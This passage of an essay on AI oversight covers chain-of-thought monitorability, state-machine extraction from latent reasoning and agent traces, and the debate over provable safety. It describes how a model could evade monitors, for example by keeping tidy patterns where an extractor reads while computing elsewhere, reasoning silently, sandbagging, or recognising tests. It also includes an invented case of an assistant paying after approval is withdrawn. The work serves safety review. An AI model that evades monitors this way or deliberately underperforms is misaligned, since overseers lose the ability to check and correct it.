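*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which predates Astra, explains why written reasoning matters to overseers. In an ordinary transformer, a result computed in a late layer can return to the early layers only as a written token, so a task that needs a long enough sequence of steps forces the model to write some of them down. On easier tasks, a model may still write out its reasoning from habit. A monitor can catch misbehaviour in that text, but innocent-looking text on an easy task is weak evidence of safety, because the model could have done its harmful reasoning silently. Looping and latent tokens give results another way back to the early layers, so they weaken the argument that long tasks force a model to write down its steps. The paper also warns that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

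In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two indirect measures of monitorability: how well models reason without writing, and how well they can control what they write. Some architectural changes improved unwritten reasoning, and so did lower perplexity (better text prediction by the base model). Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models improve. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from the institute's own tests that several properties that make systems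 monitorable are weakening.

Avoiding loops would therefore not solve the problem. It would also reduce how much of the model's computation can be extracted as a state machine, because a single pass through the layers has no repeated step from which to build transitions.

### Six questions for a reviewer

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that developers may have to train a second model to translate a model's reasoning into text that a monitor can read. An extracted state machine would be another translation of that reasoning. Only the developer and people it gives access to can record a closed model's hidden vectors, so an outside reviewer will often receive a finished machine and a claim about what it proves. The reviewer can ask six questions about them.

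1. Is the state complete? If earlier steps or facts from the prompt help to predict the next state, the machine has merged situations that the model treats differently.
2. Does the model use its latent steps? Moving them in from a matched problem should change the answer to match. Otherwise the machine may describe readable vectors that have no influence, as in Coconut on logic puzzles.
3. Did the developer measure fidelity on unseen and unusual inputs? An average over typical inputs can hide a machine that fails whenever a user refuses, changes their mind or tries to deceive the model. The reviewer should also see the score of a trivial machine.
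4. Do interventions agree with the machine? Swap tests catch a machine that predicts the outputs from states the model doesn't have.
5. Is the machine a sound abstraction for the property claimed? The argument has to cover every vector the model can produce, because a machine built from samples may lack the one transition that leads to harm.
6. Does the property capture the harm people fear? A flawless proof is of little use if the harmful outcome obeys the rule.

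A reviewer can read the property at the start but can't judge it until the other tests have established what puts the model in each state the property mentions. Before then, a rule about a state labelled "Approved" means little.

### An invented submission

Suppose a company sells a payment assistant that produces six latent tokens before each action. As safety evidence, the company submits a state machine built from 40,000 recorded conversations, with 14 states and 20 kinds of input event. On 10,000 new conversations, the machine's predictions of whether the assistant pays are 99.6 per cent accurate. A model checker has searched all 14 states and found no path to a payment without an earlier approval. The company concludes that the assistant never pays without approval.

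The reviewer first checks completeness. The current state alone predicts the next one correctly 93 per cent of the time. Adding whether the user has withdrawn an approval raises this to 97 per cent. The company adds that fact from the conversation to the state, which gives 23 reachable states, and repeats its tests. Fidelity is still 99.6 per cent, and the model checker still finds no violation.

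To test whether the latent tokens affect the assistant's action, the reviewer takes 500 pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the user approved, and moves the tokens from one conversation to the other. The action follows the moved tokens in 410 pairs, or 82 per cent. Moving tokens between conversations with the same approval status changes the action only 2 per cent of the time. The model therefore uses its latent tokens, but in the other 18 per cent of pairs it apparently relied on the prompt.

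The fidelity score is less impressive than it looks. The assistant made no payment in 9,700 of the 10,000 conversations, so a machine that always predicts "no payment" would score 97 per cent. The extracted machine is wrong in 40 conversations, and 30 of these are among the 200 in which the user withdrew an approval, so its fidelity on that group is only 85 per cent. In three of the 30, the assistant paid after the user had withdrawn approval. Rerunning the assistant confirms all three payments.

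Interventions suggest the same weakness. Swapping two states changes the next action as predicted 91 per cent of the time for most pairs, but only 54 per cent of the time for Approved and Withdrawn, so the model often fails to distinguish these two states.

Soundness is a bigger problem. With 23 states and 20 kinds of event, the machine needs 460 transitions. The recorded conversations cover 391 of them. The company filled in the other 69 by assuming the event leaves the state unchanged, and any of these assumed transitions could hide an unapproved payment. The 391 observed transitions are also based on a finite number of vectors. The model checker's result therefore applies only to the machine.

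The remaining claim is statistical. None of the 10,000 test conversations contained a payment without earlier approval, so the reviewer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 future conversations would, provided they resemble those in the test. At a million conversations a day, that still allows up to about 300 such payments daily. The reviewer could have obtained the same bound by counting these payments directly, without extracting a machine.

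The rule itself, "No payment before an approval", is also too weak. It permits all three payments made after approval was withdrawn, because an approval had come earlier. It would also permit a payment of €5,000 after an approval of €50.

The reviewer should reject the claim of proof. The machine isn't ready for use as a monitor either, since it is least reliable when a user withdraws approval. It is useful for debugging, because the tests around it helped find three real faults and a likely cause. The company can prevent the harm more simply by making the payment software refuse any payment without a current approval for that amount. Engineers can verify that check without understanding the model.

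### Debugging, monitoring and proof

Debugging requires the least of an extracted machine, because running the model is enough to confirm any fault the machine leads to.

A runtime monitor tracks a model's state as the model runs and raises an alarm when that state is dangerous. Some mistakes are acceptable, but the overseer has to know how often they happen. Suppose one run in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of harmful runs but also flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million runs, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and raises 9,999 false alarms, so about one alarm in 112 is real. The monitor can still be useful if a second check takes little work. Korbak and colleagues make a similar point about monitors of written reasoning, where many false alarms are tolerable if the system can simply generate another response. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*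 (2026) describes layers of this kind, starting with activation probes (simple classifiers that read internal vectors), followed by a model that reviews cases and an agent that investigates them. An extracted machine could work alongside the probes, but its error rates would have to be measured again after every round of training, and also against people or models that try to avoid the alarm.

A proof has to rule out every exception, including those nobody has measured. The machine must be sound, the property must be the right one, and the result covers only the exact weights and surrounding software that the proof describes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges the limits of weaker evidence, stating that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Methods for proving properties from a network's weights have so far worked on networks with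 a few hundred units, so proving something about a frontier model's latent reasoning would be a major technical advance.

### Training a model against its extractor

To make extraction easier, a developer might reward a model when its hidden states fall into a few tidy groups with regular transitions. The model could earn this reward by reorganising its computation, or by keeping a tidy pattern in the part of its vectors that the extractor reads while doing its main computation in other directions or through attention to earlier positions. The extracted machine would look better in both cases.

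The closest evidence comes from written reasoning, where Korbak and colleagues warn that training a model directly on how its reasoning looks may make the text reflect its decisions less faithfully. Developers may also indirectly select models whose problems a monitor misses, if they repeatedly use that monitor to find and fix problems in training. The same could happen with an extractor if a company kept retraining a model until its extracted machine passed review, even if it never used the extractor as a reward.

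*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) gives some grounds for optimism, since training explicitly for monitorability improved it across several settings, including in models whose monitorability had degraded. The study connects these gains to more faithful reasoning, but leaves open how well they survive further training and deliberate attempts at evasion. The choice of reward may be important, because text that helps predict what a model will do is harder to fake than text that looks safe. For an extractor, the comparable target would be states that correctly predict the effects of interventions, rather than states that form neat clusters.

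The strength of the evidence also depends on the model's design. In codebook models and the Discrete Transformer, later computation has to pass through the discrete values, so they are part of how the model computes, although attention may still combine them in ways that a small machine misses. A penalty that only encourages clustering still lets the model use information that the clusters don't capture. If a developer has trained for orderly states, a reviewer should ask for swap tests on both the original and the retrained model, and for a second extraction with a method that wasn't used in training. If the clusters are tidier but swaps predict behaviour no better, the training has probably made the model look more orderly without making the clusters a better description of how it works.

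### The debate over provable safety

Some researchers consider proof the right goal for powerful AI. Tegmark and Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that people should build powerful AI systems that provably meet human-specified requirements, using AI to find the proofs and to extract what neural networks have learned. A person doesn't have to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a simple program can check the proof. Tegmark later co-authored the work on MIPS, which turned small recurrent networks into Python programs. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a broader framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that model.

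Critics doubt that anyone can write the first two parts for the harms that matter most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to symbolic models, and that nobody has models of people and the physical world detailed enough to support strong guarantees about AI threats. A rule against manipulating a user is much harder to write than a rule against payments without approval, which the invented company still got wrong. The same sentence can inform one person and mislead another, and no set of hidden states obviously corresponds to that difference.

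Advocates can reply that many useful guarantees are narrow. A proof that an assistant can't spend money, change its own permissions or reach a particular network would rule out several routes to harm without requiring a general definition of harm. This reply is convincing for actions that pass through a component engineers control, but it is a weaker argument for extraction, because the easiest rules to specify concern visible actions, which software outside the model can usually restrict directly. Extraction would be most valuable for rules about hidden reasoning, such as "the model never plans to conceal an error", but these are the hardest to state as conditions on the model's vectors.

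Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more weight to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without verbalising their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Another is a growing need to investigate actual misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's team had reported a similar move a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which they could measure progress (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

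The newer tools work on larger models but describe them less completely. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an internal vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. Their pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 revealed cases in which the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the team checked its findings by other methods. The method works on a large commercial model, and no one has yet extracted a state machine from the hidden reasoning of such a model. But it describes only single vectors, so it provides no transitions for a model checker to search. Lindsey writes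 that concern about declining monitorability makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy techniques that inspect a model's internal activations.

These changes in priorities suggest that teams with full access to frontier models expect quicker returns from monitoring and investigation than from sound extraction. Anyone proposing a safety plan that depends on sound extraction from those models has to explain why they expect otherwise. But the changes don't prove that sound extraction is impossible.

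### Machines built from visible actions

An overseer can also build a state machine from what an agent does, without using its hidden vectors. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues did this in *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) for language model agents that repair software, browse websites and serve customers.

The method first reduces each message in a recorded run to a label, such as "search", "edit" or "execute". It then combines all the runs into a prefix tree and merges the states reached by the same label, so all the searches become one state. Finally, it deletes any transition that occurs only once in the data, unless that transition is the only way out of its state. The resulting machine always has one state per label plus a starting state.

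Across twelve public datasets, the machines had 7 to 43 states, and each took less than a second to build. They could follow nearly every step of new runs. They rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9 per cent of shuffled ones on the datasets tested, so they capture real order in the steps. A language model given the machine's current state as context predicted the agent's next action better than an existing method based on stored workflows on all eight datasets compared, and the difference was statistically significant on six.

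The machines also helped predict failure. A score based on how runs moved through the states ranked a failed run above a successful one up to 94 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For a coding agent, a monitor could rank failing runs above passing ones before the runs finished. These results are useful for runtime monitoring, and anyone with the logs can obtain them, whether or not the model loops.

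But each state records only the latest action. Suppose the payment assistant's logs contain two kinds of run: "approve, look up account, pay" and "refuse, look up account, stop". Merging the two look-ups into one state creates a machine that also allows "refuse, look up account, pay", so a model checker would report a violation that never happened. Deleting rare transitions causes the opposite error, a missed violation. If the assistant once paid immediately after a refusal, that transition would be deleted, even though it may be the most important event in the logs.

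Rare behaviour would be hard to capture in any case. Cho and colleagues calculate that about 693 runs are enough to observe all 51 transitions of one machine with 95 per cent confidence, if each occurs in at least 1 per cent of runs. The same formula gives about 6.9 million runs for transitions that occur in one run in a million.

In one experiment, a single machine built from the runs of four language models replayed every run of each model. The researchers took this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the sequence of actions more than the model does. An overseer could therefore reuse the machine when a company replaces its model, but couldn't use its transitions to tell the four models apart. The models may still differ in how often they take each transition.

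The labels also omit most of the content. Payments of €50 and €5,000 look identical unless someone defines separate labels for them, which adds a state for each label. No set of labels would reveal reasoning that doesn't change the actions. *Astra is hard to monitor* notes that monitors that see only actions can't easily detect when a model deliberately underperforms on a test or recognises that it is being tested.
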